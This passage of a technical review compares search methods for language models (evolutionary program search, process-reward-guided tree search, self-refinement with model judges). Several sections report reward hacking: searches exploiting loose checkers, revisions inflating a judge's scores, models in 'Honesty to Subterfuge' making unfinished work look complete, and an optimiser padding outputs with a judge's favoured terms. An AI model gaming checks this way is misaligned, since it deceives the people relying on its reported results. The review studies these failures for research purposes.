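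However, on five problems at least one of the two methods that build on earlier programs beat independent sampling. Independent sampling beat both only on the problem about sums and differences of sets. Most of the gaps are small. On circle packing, for example, independent sampling came within about 0.15% of the best score. The largest gap is about 9%, on the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points so that no three form a very small triangle. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

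Independent sampling fell further behind in machine-learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours to produce its predictions. It matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such competitions, in only two of ten, while sequential sampling did so in six. On ten optimisation problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have committed to poor directions early because it works in strict sequence, or wasted its limited attempts on small edits.

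### Keeping only the best program

A simpler test would change only whether each round starts from the best program so far. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) come close to this in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*. Their method stores a single program. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 independent edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if the edit scores at least as well. They compared Hill Sampling with the same total number of model responses from repeated sampling, in which every edit starts from the original program.

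The table shows the results over three runs per method. The best scores come from separate runs with different lengths and time limits.

| Problem | Model | Responses per run | Hill Sampling against repeated sampling | Best Hill Sampling score | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | gpt-oss-20b | 12,800 | Clearly ahead | 2.635983 | 2.635863 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | Mistral Small 24B | 5,120 | Ahead | 0.380898 | 0.380923 |
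| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | OLMo 3.1 32B | 38,400 | About level | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |

On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. On the Erdős problem, repeated sampling did well on average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling with 512 edits per round. On the sets problem, every method's best run reached the same score. Each problem used a different model, so it isn't clear how much of this pattern is due to the problem and how much to the model.

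With a good evaluator and an equal number of attempts, building on the best program can thus find better solutions than repeatedly editing the original. Most of the other features that evolutionary systems add seem unnecessary, at least on the Erdős problem. Beck and colleagues tried keeping several parents, encouraging variety, running separate subpopulations and showing the model its program's printed output. None significantly improved on Hill Sampling, and most made it worse.

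Liu and colleagues give a reason not to generalise this too far. When progress stalls, their system, EvoX, changes how it chooses parents and what kinds of edits it requests. It beat evolutionary systems with more rigid strategies on most of nearly 200 tasks. In one task, assigning AI models to graphics chips, improving a rule that picks the least busy chip soon stopped helping, and further progress required treating the task as a packing problem. A search that only edits its best program could easily get stuck there. Because the comparison is between evolutionary systems, we can't tell from it whether repeated sampling alone would have found the packing approach.

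### How much the starting point matters

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, compared repeated sampling, in which a model repeatedly edits the same starting solution, with 12 simple loops that build on earlier results. Both used the same number of tokens. Most of the loops beat repeated sampling at finding the shortest route through 100 cities, but most did worse than it on circle packing. On each of the five tasks, some loops beat repeated sampling, but different loops won on different tasks. With 12 loops, one might also win by luck.

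The circle-packing result seems to conflict with Hill Sampling's, possibly because the 12 loops didn't get very far. Their best scores averaged 2.44, compared with 2.636 for Hill Sampling's best. Over a short search, trying many different first edits may be more useful than improving an early one. The studies also used different prompts and models of different sizes.

The loops' programs became less varied over time, as also happened when models repeatedly rewrote programs without selection. Forcing the loops to keep more varied programs didn't reliably help. The scores of the first few programs were a better guide to the final result, so Sakarvadia and colleagues spent part of the budget on independent edits and then started the loop from the best of them. This improved the results of three established systems, including ShinkaEvolve, by 2–21% with the same total budget. Fresh sampling can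 therefore find a promising starting program for evolution to improve.

A bad starting program can also limit a search. The usual starting program for the sets problem considers only whole numbers below 250, but the best known solution includes much larger numbers, potentially in the millions. When Beck and colleagues removed the starting program, switched to a different model, told it roughly what a good set looks like and gave the programs more time, the search reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score instead of 96%. But removing the starting program made the results much worse on the Erdős problem and made little difference on circle packing.

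People can make a bigger difference by changing the problem. All three methods in the $20 comparison reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, just below the earlier record of 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions more easily. With the same budget, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

The wording of the prompt matters too. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three without them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, mentioning a relevant theorem sometimes decided whether the search improved on a known result or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), about people who work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months adjusting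 their problems and scoring rules to guide the system towards valid solutions. These experts are running a slower search around the automated one, and a count of model samples does not include it.

### What changes during a search

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary systems to find out where the improvements come from. The runs lasted 100 iterations each and covered mathematical problems and programming contests.

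The chain of parents from the final program back to the first was short, with a median of six edits for mathematics and four for the contests. Most iterations went into branches that the final program did not descend from. This limits how far selection could have moved the model. If each edit depends only on its parent, 100 iterations can make a particular chain of six edits at most about 1.2 billion times as likely as in one unaided attempt, because there are that many ways to place six successes among 100 tries. That is far more than the factor of 100 for a single round of selection, but far less than the factor of 10⁶⁰ for best-of-4 at each of 100 steps.

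The later edits in the mathematical runs often did work that didn't need a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted the constants in each with a standard tuning method, using 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of them. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the final result of the run, 13 did at least as well. For one version of the Heilbronn problem, tuning an intermediate program gave a score of 0.886, while the full evolutionary run reached only 0.521.

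The searches also repeated themselves, and in the median run about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had previously deleted from the same chain of programs. Edits that brought in an outside library were the most likely to improve the score, followed by edits that made the program more efficient or changed the structure of the algorithm. But the most common edits adjusted constants. All this suggests that much of what looks like compounding is ordinary numerical tuning. The early structural changes are harder to explain this way, because the tuning method needed a suitable program to work on.

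### Three meanings of a new solution

Claims that program search finds "new" solutions can mean three different things, and the experiments don't all measure the same one.

A solution can beat every published result and still be easy for the model to find. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method beat the published results, and Novikov and colleagues also report improved constructions on about 20% of more than 50 other mathematical problems. But in the $20 comparison, independent sampling equalled AlphaEvolve's record for the uncertainty inequality and slightly beat it for the ratio of distances. The Gemini models' training data ended several months before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so the models probably weren't repeating answers they had read.

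Conversely, a published result can be outside a model's practical reach. For the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592 spheres, which AlphaEvolve improved to 593, but none of the $20 methods got beyond 438.

A solution can also be absent from n fresh samples. The comparisons between evolution and repeated sampling test whether any fresh sample scores as well as evolution's best solution, and the result depends on n. On the Erdős problem, three runs of repeated sampling made about 15,000 attempts without matching Hill Sampling. If all the attempts were equally likely to succeed, each probably had less than a one in 5,000 chance. The chance could be one in 10,000, in which case a somewhat larger budget would find such a solution, or one in 10³⁰, in which case no realistic budget would.

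Finally, a solution can be improbable under the model. This meaning matters most for the claim that repeated search reaches what a model would almost never produce unaided, but it is also the hardest to measure. With an open model, one can multiply the probabilities of a program's tokens, but the result is tiny even for an ordinary program. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 90% probability, the exact text has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The claim depends instead on the total probability of all the programs that would do equally well, and there may be an enormous number of them.

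Pelleriti and colleagues come closest to measuring this. For each of 36 moments when a search had found a new best program, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs achieved a median of 76% of the original's score. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes the improvement broadly repeatable. The 76% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the parent program in the prompt may already have scored higher. In one of their examples, the repeated attempts reached 96% by going back to the parent.

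The repeated attempts also started from the late prompt, after the search had already collected good programs, so they show how likely the last step was, not how likely the final program was from the original prompt. The best support for the pessimistic reading would be a chain of individually likely steps that leads to a result that was very unlikely at the outset. AlphaEvolve's 15 mutations might be such a chain, but nobody can tell from the number of mutations, since the model might also have written an equally good program in one attempt.

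The answer also depends on whether "solution" means the program or its output. A model is very unlikely to write the positions of 26 circles correctly to ten decimal places. It is much more likely to write a program that tries many random arrangements and improves each one with a standard optimisation library. Hill Sampling's best circle-packing program does this, with 128 restarts. A search can therefore return an answer that the model would almost never write directly, even if repeated sampling could readily have found the program that computed it.

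### Loose checkers

A search can also score well by exploiting a mistake in the evaluator. Beck and colleagues saw this on the sets problem, which asks for a set of whole numbers that has many different differences but few different sums. If U is the set, and |U − U| and |U + U| are the numbers of distinct differences and sums, the score is

1 + ln(|U − U| / |U + U|) / ln(2 max(U) + 1).

Unless the checker requires whole numbers, scaling down a set's elements can inflate its score. For example, a set with 10% more differences than sums and a largest element of 1,000 scores about 1.01. Dividing every element by a million leaves the numbers of sums and differences the same but makes the denominator in the score tiny. This raises the score to about 49, while the record is below 2.

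Beck and colleagues rewrote the checker to require a list of distinct, non-negative whole numbers that includes zero. The new checker rejects numbers large enough to cause arithmetic errors, and it recalculates the score instead of using the one the program reports. They also strengthened the checkers for the other two problems.

In circle packing, who holds the record can depend on how much overlap the checker allows. Many checkers allow a tiny overlap between circles so that they don't reject valid packings because of rounding errors. The latest records differ by less than one part in 100 million, so a program can gain a meaningful advantage by using up this allowance. Beck and colleagues permitted a tiny overlap during most of their experiments but none for their record. Two rival results from the web failed this stricter check. After their circles were shrunk slightly, one scored just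 below Hill Sampling's record and the other just above it.

Programs can also fit particular test cases without exploiting an obvious error. In the programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs on private tests that the searches hadn't used. For two of the four systems, improvements on the public tests did not carry over to the private tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve, another open-source system, gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

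An obvious defence is to test a program on fresh data before using it. Novikov and colleagues did this when AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. They evolved the rule on past workloads and checked it on recent ones that the search hadn't seen. Once in use, the rule recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have gone unused.

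Random variation in the scores can mislead a search too. Gideoni and colleagues had several methods design scaffolds, sequences of model calls that answer competition mathematics questions. Each search kept the scaffold with the highest score on a small validation set. On new questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for every automated method and by about five for a simple majority vote, which did better than all of them. The searches had mostly picked scaffolds whose high validation scores were due to luck. When they retested the most promising scaffolds from independent sampling before choosing one, the chosen scaffold beat all the earlier ones and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

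## How errors in judging partial progress limit search

Program search can run a finished program and score its answer. Per-step selection has to choose among opening lines that don't yet compute anything, so its scores are predictions about how the rest of the work will go. Errors in those predictions largely determine what the search finds.

### What half a solution is worth

In the combination-lock example, the value of a partial output was the base policy's chance of going on to succeed. For tasks that aren't simply pass or fail, it is the average final score the base policy would get without further selection. If r(y) is the final score of a complete output y, then

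V(y₁…yₕ) = E[r(y) | y₁…yₕ],

where the expectation runs over the base policy's completions. Suppose a model has written half a proof. If it finishes that half 100 times and 30 of the proofs are valid, the half is worth about 0.3. A stronger model might succeed 90 times from the same text, so the value depends on the policy as well as the text. Nor is it a grade for correctness. A line that restates the question is true but makes no progress, and a wrong turn may cost very little if the model reliably notices it.

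Completing every fragment 100 times during a search would take too much compute, so developers train a process reward model to predict the result. Early versions learned from human judgments of each step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, generated the labels automatically. A policy wrote full solutions, then completed each one several times from every intermediate step. The share of correct completions became the label for the fragment up to that step. With 16 completions, the label for a fragment with a true value of 0.5 is typically off by about 0.12. Rohatgi and colleagues use less compute by labelling every fragment of a solution with that solution's final score and relying on training to average over similar fragments.

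In both cases the labels come from fragments that the sampled policy tends to write. A search can reach fragments that rarely appeared in training, and the predictions are less reliable on those fragments.

### Exact values can still mislead

Even a perfect evaluator can mislead a search, because the value it reports for a partial solution reflects what the policy usually achieves from there, not the best it could achieve. Rohatgi and colleagues show this for beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step.

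In the 20-step version of the example, the base policy chooses 0 or 1 at random at each step. Opening with 1 guarantees a reward of 1/512. Opening with 0 earns a reward of 1, but only if the last ten choices are all 0. The base policy does that one time in 1,024, so an opening 0 has half the value of an opening 1. A beam search that keeps up to 512 partial solutions discards every one that opens with 0, and ends up with 1/512. Sampling each choice in proportion to its base probability times its value opens with 0 a third of the time. After an opening 0, weighting by value leads it to the full reward, so its average reward is at least 1/3.

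In some real problems, a correct first step looks unpromising until the rest of the solution is worked out. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad in which a line rotates around one point of a set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot. The solution takes a few sentences and no specialist knowledge, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. It begins with a line that splits the points roughly in half, and the reason for this choice is clear only once one understands how the line moves. A model that couldn't finish the argument would give this opening a low value, and the value would be accurate for that model.

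### A 10% error over 10,000 steps

Rohatgi and colleagues also show how a small, consistent error can add up. In their example, a base policy writes a string of letters, choosing A, B or C with equal probability each time. A string is valid if it contains no C. A and B are equally good, so valid strings should contain about equal numbers of each. The true value of a string is zero if it contains a C, and otherwise (2/3) raised to the number of letters still to come.

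Suppose the evaluator overvalues every string that ends in A by 10%. If the search samples in proportion to base probability times score, it picks A with probability

1.1 / (1.1 + 1) = 52.4%.

After 400 letters, the average string contains about 210 As instead of 200. The standard deviation is 10, so the shift is about one standard deviation and would be hard to notice in any single string. After 10,000 letters, the average is 5,238 instead of 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so the shift is nearly five standard deviations. The shift becomes easier to notice in longer strings because the bias grows in proportion to length, while random variation grows only with the square root of length.

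Every string is still valid, because a string containing C still scores zero, but the strings appear with the wrong frequencies. A valid string of 10,000 letters with equal numbers of As and Bs should be quite ordinary, yet the search produces each such string about 85,000 times less often than it should. This doesn't matter to someone who needs one valid string, but it does if the user wants a representative set of outputs, or if A stands for something that the final score ignores, such as a habit of writing insecure code.

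The problem barely shows in the KL divergence from the base policy. Avoiding C for 10,000 letters, as the task requires, takes about 4,055 nats, and the preference for A adds only 11.

The error does far more damage if the search always keeps the highest score. Best-of-4 at each step would pick A whenever one of the four candidates is an A, so about 81% of the valid letters would be As. An overvaluation of 0.1% would have the same effect, because the search keeps the top score however small its lead.

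The errors don't accumulate if the evaluator's scores are consistent, meaning that each partial output's score equals the average score of its possible continuations, weighted by their probability under the base policy. The search then samples exactly from the distribution that the evaluator's scores for finished strings imply. If those scores are within 10% of the truth, no string's probability can be off by more than about 21%, however long the string is. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that there is no particular reason to expect this consistency from a model trained separately to predict values.

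### A score that arrives one step late

In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, each action is 0 or 1 and the reward is the share of 1s. The base policy picks each action half the time, while the target policy picks 1 about 73% of the time. After each action, the evaluator gives the score that was correct one action earlier.

This score is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it does not help the search choose the next action. Adding a 0 and adding a 1 always get the same score, because the score does not yet reflect the new action. The search therefore behaves exactly like the base policy and produces 50% 1s, no matter how many steps it takes.

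Something similar could happen when a process reward model evaluates a mathematical solution. The score might not drop after a bad substitution until a later line makes the contradiction obvious, and by then the search has discarded the alternatives.

### Allowing the search to go back

The late score does contain useful information, but it concerns a choice the search has already made. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method called VGB that can use it, because it sometimes deletes the latest action. If V̂ is the evaluator's estimate, then from a partial output y, VGB gives each possible next action a the weight

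π₀(a | y) · V̂(y, a),

and gives deletion the weight V̂(y). It picks one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight. Half the time it stays where it is, which is a technical device to make sure that the process settles down.

In the late-score example, VGB deletes a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time, not counting these pauses. The deletions gradually correct the mix, even though the score never helps VGB choose between adding a 0 and adding a 1.

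VGB also prevents the 10% error from building up. Overrating a string that ends in A makes VGB more likely to move to it, but raises the weight on deleting that A by the same factor. Over a long run, these effects cancel for complete outputs. VGB visits each one with probability proportional to π₀(y) · V̂(y), so errors in the scores of partial outputs can slow it down but can't bias the result. Like QAlign, VGB has a fixed target distribution, so running it for longer doesn't push it further from the base policy.

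The main guarantee assumes that the evaluator scores finished outputs exactly and that no partial score is wrong by more than a constant factor. VGB also needs many more moves than an ordinary search. Ignoring constants and logarithms, one run takes H² moves for an output of H steps. A run may stop on an unfinished output and have to be repeated, so the total can reach H³, or 64 million moves for 400 steps. A refinement reduces the total to about H², or 160,000 moves.

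Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that does not require an exact final score and requires the errors to be small only on average over outputs of the target policy. VGB then gives most good outputs a probability lower than it should be by a factor roughly proportional to H. Best-of-n with an accurate final check can make up for this.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure either assumption, because it makes the evaluator accurate on average over the base policy's outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the base policy makes 40 random binary choices. An output earns a reward only if it begins with 20 zeros, and one ending earns far more than the others. The evaluator scores the first half correctly but gives every later continuation of the 20 zeros the same score. Its average relative error on base outputs is about one in a million, because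 the base policy almost never begins with 20 zeros. The target policy always does, and about half the time it writes the ending with the highest reward. A method that relies on these scores alone can only guess which of about a million endings that is.

The experiments are fairly small. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a language model to write balanced brackets and compared VGB with methods that select block by block. No setting of those methods clearly beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another test, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than sampling without backtracking (an error of 70 compared with 92), but the two methods did not clearly differ in the types of data or the number of distinct tests. VGB usually needed more computation to achieve these benefits.

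### When the luckiest branch wins

Errors with no consistent direction can also hurt a search. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse a search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate at each step. They model each score as the true value plus a limited bias and random noise that is independent for each candidate. As with hacking under best-of-n, the top score among many candidates is partly due to luck.

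Suppose only one candidate can still lead to the right answer. Its true value is two points higher than that of every other candidate, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of one point. A single bad candidate outscores it 8% of the time. The chance that at least one does rises to 18% with three bad candidates, 41% with 15 and 62% with 63. Drawing more candidates therefore helps only if it adds enough good ones to outweigh the greater chance that a bad one scores highest.

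Joo and Klabjan's theorems show that as a search gets deeper, a bad branch is more likely to have outscored the good ones at some point, even if the scores get no noisier. Joo and Klabjan assume that noise never increases with depth, because later steps are closer to the answer and easier to judge. Their own description is slightly different, since it says that bad branches become increasingly likely to receive spuriously high scores as the reasoning gets deeper. If every step has a 2% chance of losing the last good branch, a 50-step search keeps it only 36% of the time.

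The analysis also treats this loss as permanent. Joo and Klabjan call a partial solution viable if at least one correct solution starts with it. Taken literally, this includes almost every partial solution short enough to leave room for a correction, because a model can write that it made a mistake and start again. The argument therefore needs a more practical definition, in which a branch counts as lost if the policy is very unlikely to recover from it. One bad selection does less harm when the model often catches its own mistakes.

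Keeping several branches provides some protection, since enough bad candidates must outscore all the good ones to fill every place. But if the bad candidates are near copies of each other, one mistake by the evaluator can raise all their scores together. The remedy that Joo and Klabjan propose is to choose the set of m candidates that maximises

Σ sᵢ − B √(Σ Kᵢⱼ),

where sᵢ is a candidate's score, Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between two of the chosen candidates (from 0 to 1, and 1 for a candidate paired with itself), and B sets the strength of the penalty.

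The square root is 4 for four near-identical candidates and 2 for four unrelated ones. With B = 0.5, four copies that score 0.9 each total 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, while four unrelated candidates that score 0.75 each total 3 − 1 = 2, so the search keeps the unrelated ones. The formula follows from assuming that the evaluator makes similar errors on similar texts. B limits how large and how irregular those errors can be, and the penalty equals the largest amount by which they could inflate the total score.

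### Tree search against best-of-n

*Rewarding Progress* gave strong evidence in 2024 that search guided by good step scores can beat best-of-n. Setlur and colleagues trained process reward models for three of Google's Gemma models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and tested them on competition-style mathematics. Beam search was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-n with the same test-time budget. It also needed 1.5 to 5 times less computation to reach the same accuracy according to the paper's summary, or 5 to 10 times less according to its detailed results.

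These gains depended on what the scores measured. Ranking partial solutions by value alone can favour a poor step from a promising position over a good step from a weaker one. In one example from Setlur and colleagues, the search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points and discards one that raises it by 20. They therefore added a measure of progress, which is how much a step changes the chance of success.

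They measured this progress under another policy, called the prover. A prover that almost always succeeds or almost always fails can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Suppose the base policy succeeds 20% of the time after one step and 40% after another. A prover that gets four attempts and a perfect check succeeds 59% and 87% of the time, which widens the gap from 20 points to 28. With 32 attempts, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time after either step, so the gap almost vanishes. In tests with the smallest model, a prover based on best-of-4 worked better than one based on best-of-2 or best-of-32.

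With these scores, beam search also found at least one correct solution more often than the same number of independent samples did. This suggests that accurate step scores can help a model find solutions it would otherwise miss in practice, as well as choose among those it would have found anyway.

Joo and Klabjan ran a more recent test and got less favourable results for ordinary step-level search. They used two small models and an existing process reward model, without further training. The step-level search kept a quarter of the candidates at each step and drew four continuations from each one it kept. The table gives the average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems, from school level to a hard competition.

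| Model and number of candidates | Best-of-n | Step-level search | With similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 48.7% | 45.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 49.9% | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 40.4% | 39.7% | 41.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 41.1% | 43.1% | 44.5% |

Ordinary step-level search beat best-of-n in five of the 16 combinations of model, problem set and budget, and lost in nine. The version with the similarity penalty won in 11 and tied in the other five.

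Joo and Klabjan report that the penalty improved step-level search by a relative 17–35% on average. The accuracies in their results table imply smaller averages, from 3% to 28% depending on the model and budget. Much of the relative gain comes from competition problems that all the methods usually failed. For example, accuracy on one set of 30 problems rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, which means only two or three more problems were solved. Averaged over all 16 combinations, the penalty adds about two percentage points to ordinary step-level search and leaves it 1.4 points ahead of best-of-n.

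The results also don't show step-level search getting worse with a larger budget. It lost to best-of-n in six of eight cases with 16 candidates, but in only three of eight with 64. The larger search kept 16 branches instead of four, so a few branches that scored well by luck may have been less likely to displace the rest.

Joo and Klabjan report that *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) found that tree search could do worse than best-of-n because the step scores were inaccurate. The gap widened as the search went deeper and when the problems differed from those the evaluator was trained on.

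A likely reason the results differ from those of 2024 is how well the evaluator fitted the policy. Setlur and colleagues trained evaluators specifically for the models they were searching with. An off-the-shelf evaluator may predict how well some other model would finish the solution. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their models, problems and search methods. If it is right, tree search would be a good choice mainly for developers who have the resources to train an evaluator for each policy.

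### Whether bad scores stall a search or misdirect it

These failures could mean that inaccurate scores keep a search from going far. If the errors are unrelated to the content, the search keeps a nearly random candidate at each step, and its outputs resemble what the policy would have written without selection. With exact scores and normally distributed values, the best of four candidates is on average about one standard deviation better than a typical one. If the noise is three times as large as the real differences between candidates, the chosen candidate's advantage falls to about a third of a standard deviation. On this reading, the exponential figures for repeated selection overstate what a real search can do, because much of the selection is based on noise.

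Bad scores can instead send the search far in the wrong direction, but only if their errors repeatedly favour the same thing, such as confident wording or a familiar but unsuitable method. The effect of selection then compounds, as in the pessimistic case, but towards something nobody asked for. The 10% preference for A works like this, while the late score only stalls the search.

The extreme-value argument is therefore less alarming than it first appears, because it assumes independent noise. Such noise can make a search lose a good branch, but it doesn't consistently push the search in one direction afterwards. The similarity penalty, by contrast, protects against errors that similar candidates share.

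Joo and Klabjan's experiments mostly fit the stalling account. They added random noise to the step scores on 100 problems, and even at a level they call extreme, ordinary step-level search lost only 16.9% of its accuracy. It still solved roughly six problems in ten, presumably because the policy wrote every candidate and could solve many of the problems unaided. In the main tests, which used the imperfect scores without added noise, step-level search did worse than a single answer made of the model's most likely tokens in only one of the 16 combinations. But the added noise had no consistent direction by design, and accuracy on mathematics problems doesn't show whether the wrong answers have something in common.

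Measuring the KL divergence wouldn't settle the question either, because it shows how far selection has moved the policy but not in which direction.

A more direct test would estimate value from its definition. A researcher could take the partial solutions that the search kept at several depths, have the base policy complete each one many times without selection, and compare the results with fresh attempts from the original prompt. If the search has stalled, the completions will succeed about as often as the fresh attempts, and their failures will be about as varied. If the search has gone in the wrong direction, the completions will succeed less often than the fresh attempts, and their success rate will keep falling with depth while the evaluator's scores rise. Separate runs will also tend to fail in the same way.

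## What happens when a model refines its work for a model judge

A process reward model gives a search only a number, which the search uses to choose among the policy's outputs. A model judge can also explain what should change. In iterative refinement, those comments go into the context of the writing model, which then revises its previous draft. The judge's mistaken preferences can therefore shape the work even if nobody selects among drafts and no weights change.

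Suppose the judge overrates essays that end with a moral, and the author ends one essay in 1,000 that way. Best-of-16 returns an essay with a moral at most 1.6% of the time. But if the judge comments that the essay needs a clearer lesson, the author will probably add one in the next draft. The moral then tends to stay in later drafts, while new comments push the essay towards the judge's other preferences. When this raises the judge's score without improving the work, researchers call it in-context reward hacking. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists it alongside reward hacking during training.

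### Five revisions of 23 college essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a model judge's scores with those of human readers. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, commented on the essay and gave scores from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, plus an overall score. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay in response. They repeated this five times, and each new draft replaced the last regardless of its score. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs, and GPT-4 did in another.

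The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds. This gave four combinations, and so 92 sequences of drafts for each model.

Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to rate the essays on the same criteria. Three of them rated each essay, and no one saw two versions of the same essay, so raters couldn't reward visible effort at revision. A second model judge, using the same model and criteria as the first, scored each essay individually. It saw none of the earlier exchange and didn't influence the revisions.

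With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell at the last revision. Grammar was the exception, since both sets of scores kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or got worse towards the end.

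One of the GPT-3.5 sequences shows how this can happen. The essay is about a student who learns to lead a school choral-speaking team. After the first revision, the judge gave it 7 for depth, and its feedback was to reflect more on the wider lesson. The author added two sentences about building trust and inspiring others, and the depth score rose to 9. But the essay already included the point that leaders should inspire people rather than force them, and the new sentences came after a closing joke that had made a better ending. In the next round, the author returned the text unchanged, and the judge lowered the depth score to 8 and the detail score from 9 to 7, so a difference of a point or two on one essay means little.

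The gap was smaller with GPT-4. The GPT-4 judge still gave higher scores than the human raters did, but the human scores were rising in the later revisions. A brief search found no repeat of the experiment with current models and human raters, so it is unclear whether the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 has continued.

### Shared history without selection

The winner's curse can't explain the gap, because nobody picked the highest-scoring draft. The model wrote one new version per round and the loop always kept it, so the model's divergence from the base policy in the same loop was zero.

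Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge misread the criteria in the same way because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the outside judge was also the same model, yet with GPT-3.5 its scores stayed close to the human ones. The outside judge didn't have the record of earlier drafts and comments. A judge with that record can see that the author followed its advice, and may score the new draft higher for that reason.

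Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing a context matters more than its length. When the GPT-3.5 author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap became statistically insignificant even though one of them saw more than one round, so a long history alone doesn't explain it.

Showing the author only one round while the judge sees three may not be a simple fix. Each combination had only 23 essays, so a real gap could have been too small to reach significance. It is also hard to see why limiting what the author sees would make the judge more reliable. The evidence for an outside judge is easier to interpret, but it only supports using that judge to monitor the loop, because the author never received the outside judge's comments. If it had, later drafts might have started to exploit that judge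 too.

A loop can also get its feedback from an audience. Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Alexander Pan and others in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement from a simulated audience, and the tweets also became more toxic. This failure differs slightly from the one with the essays, because the tweets may really have become more engaging. The toxicity was a side effect that the feedback didn't measure.

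### Repeated attempts with reflection

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied loops in which the feedback was a reward from an automatic rule. They used tasks in which a model could earn a high reward only through a dishonest shortcut, such as making unfinished work look complete. The model saw its reward after each attempt. If the reward was low, they prompted it to reflect on how to do better, and it tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections still in context.

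On one of these tasks, GPT-4o-mini never took the shortcut in 10,000 independent attempts, but took it in about 2% of runs with reflection. Zero cases in 10,000 suggest a true rate below about 0.03%. At that rate, a set of ten independent attempts would include the shortcut at most 0.3% of the time, so selecting one attempt from each set could not produce it more often than that. Reflection probably raised the rate above this limit because it changed what the model read before the next attempt. For the other models, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%.

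We can infer little from these percentages about ordinary work, where an honest attempt can usually earn a good score. In these tests, the model kept seeing that honest attempts scored badly, and a prompt kept asking it to find something better. Without further training, reflection never led the model to the shortcut on the most extreme task, which required it to alter its own reward function.

Still, the result shows that testing a model on single attempts can miss behaviour that appears after a few rounds of feedback. It also fits the pessimistic account of how repeated refinement moves a model away from its usual behaviour. A reflection that identifies what the reward measures is not unlikely text, but once it is in the context, it can make a previously very rare action likely.

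Stronger models found the shortcut more often and in fewer attempts, which seems to contradict the essay experiment. This may be because the essay experiment replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as both author and judge, so the judge improved along with the author. In the experiments by McKee-Reid and colleagues, the reward rule stayed the same while the model got better at working out what it rewarded. If so, a stronger judge reduces the risk and a stronger author increases it, but neither study varied the two separately.

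### When a prompt carries the flaw

In the production case mentioned in the first section, the loop revised a prompt instead of an answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems for reviewing contracts and checking legal compliance, in which one model, the optimiser, rewrites a second model's instructions to improve the second model's scores. In this case, a judge compared the reviewing model's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser learned to wrap every explanation in a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms, which raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. Nothing in the earlier revisions had led the optimiser to those terms.

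This loop does involve selection, because it keeps or rejects each version of the prompt by its average score over many cases. Selecting on the average favours edits that raise the judge's scores across many cases. On a set of 100 explanations, a preamble that turns 50 failures into passes will score higher than a real improvement that fixes five difficult cases, even if the preamble adds nothing useful.

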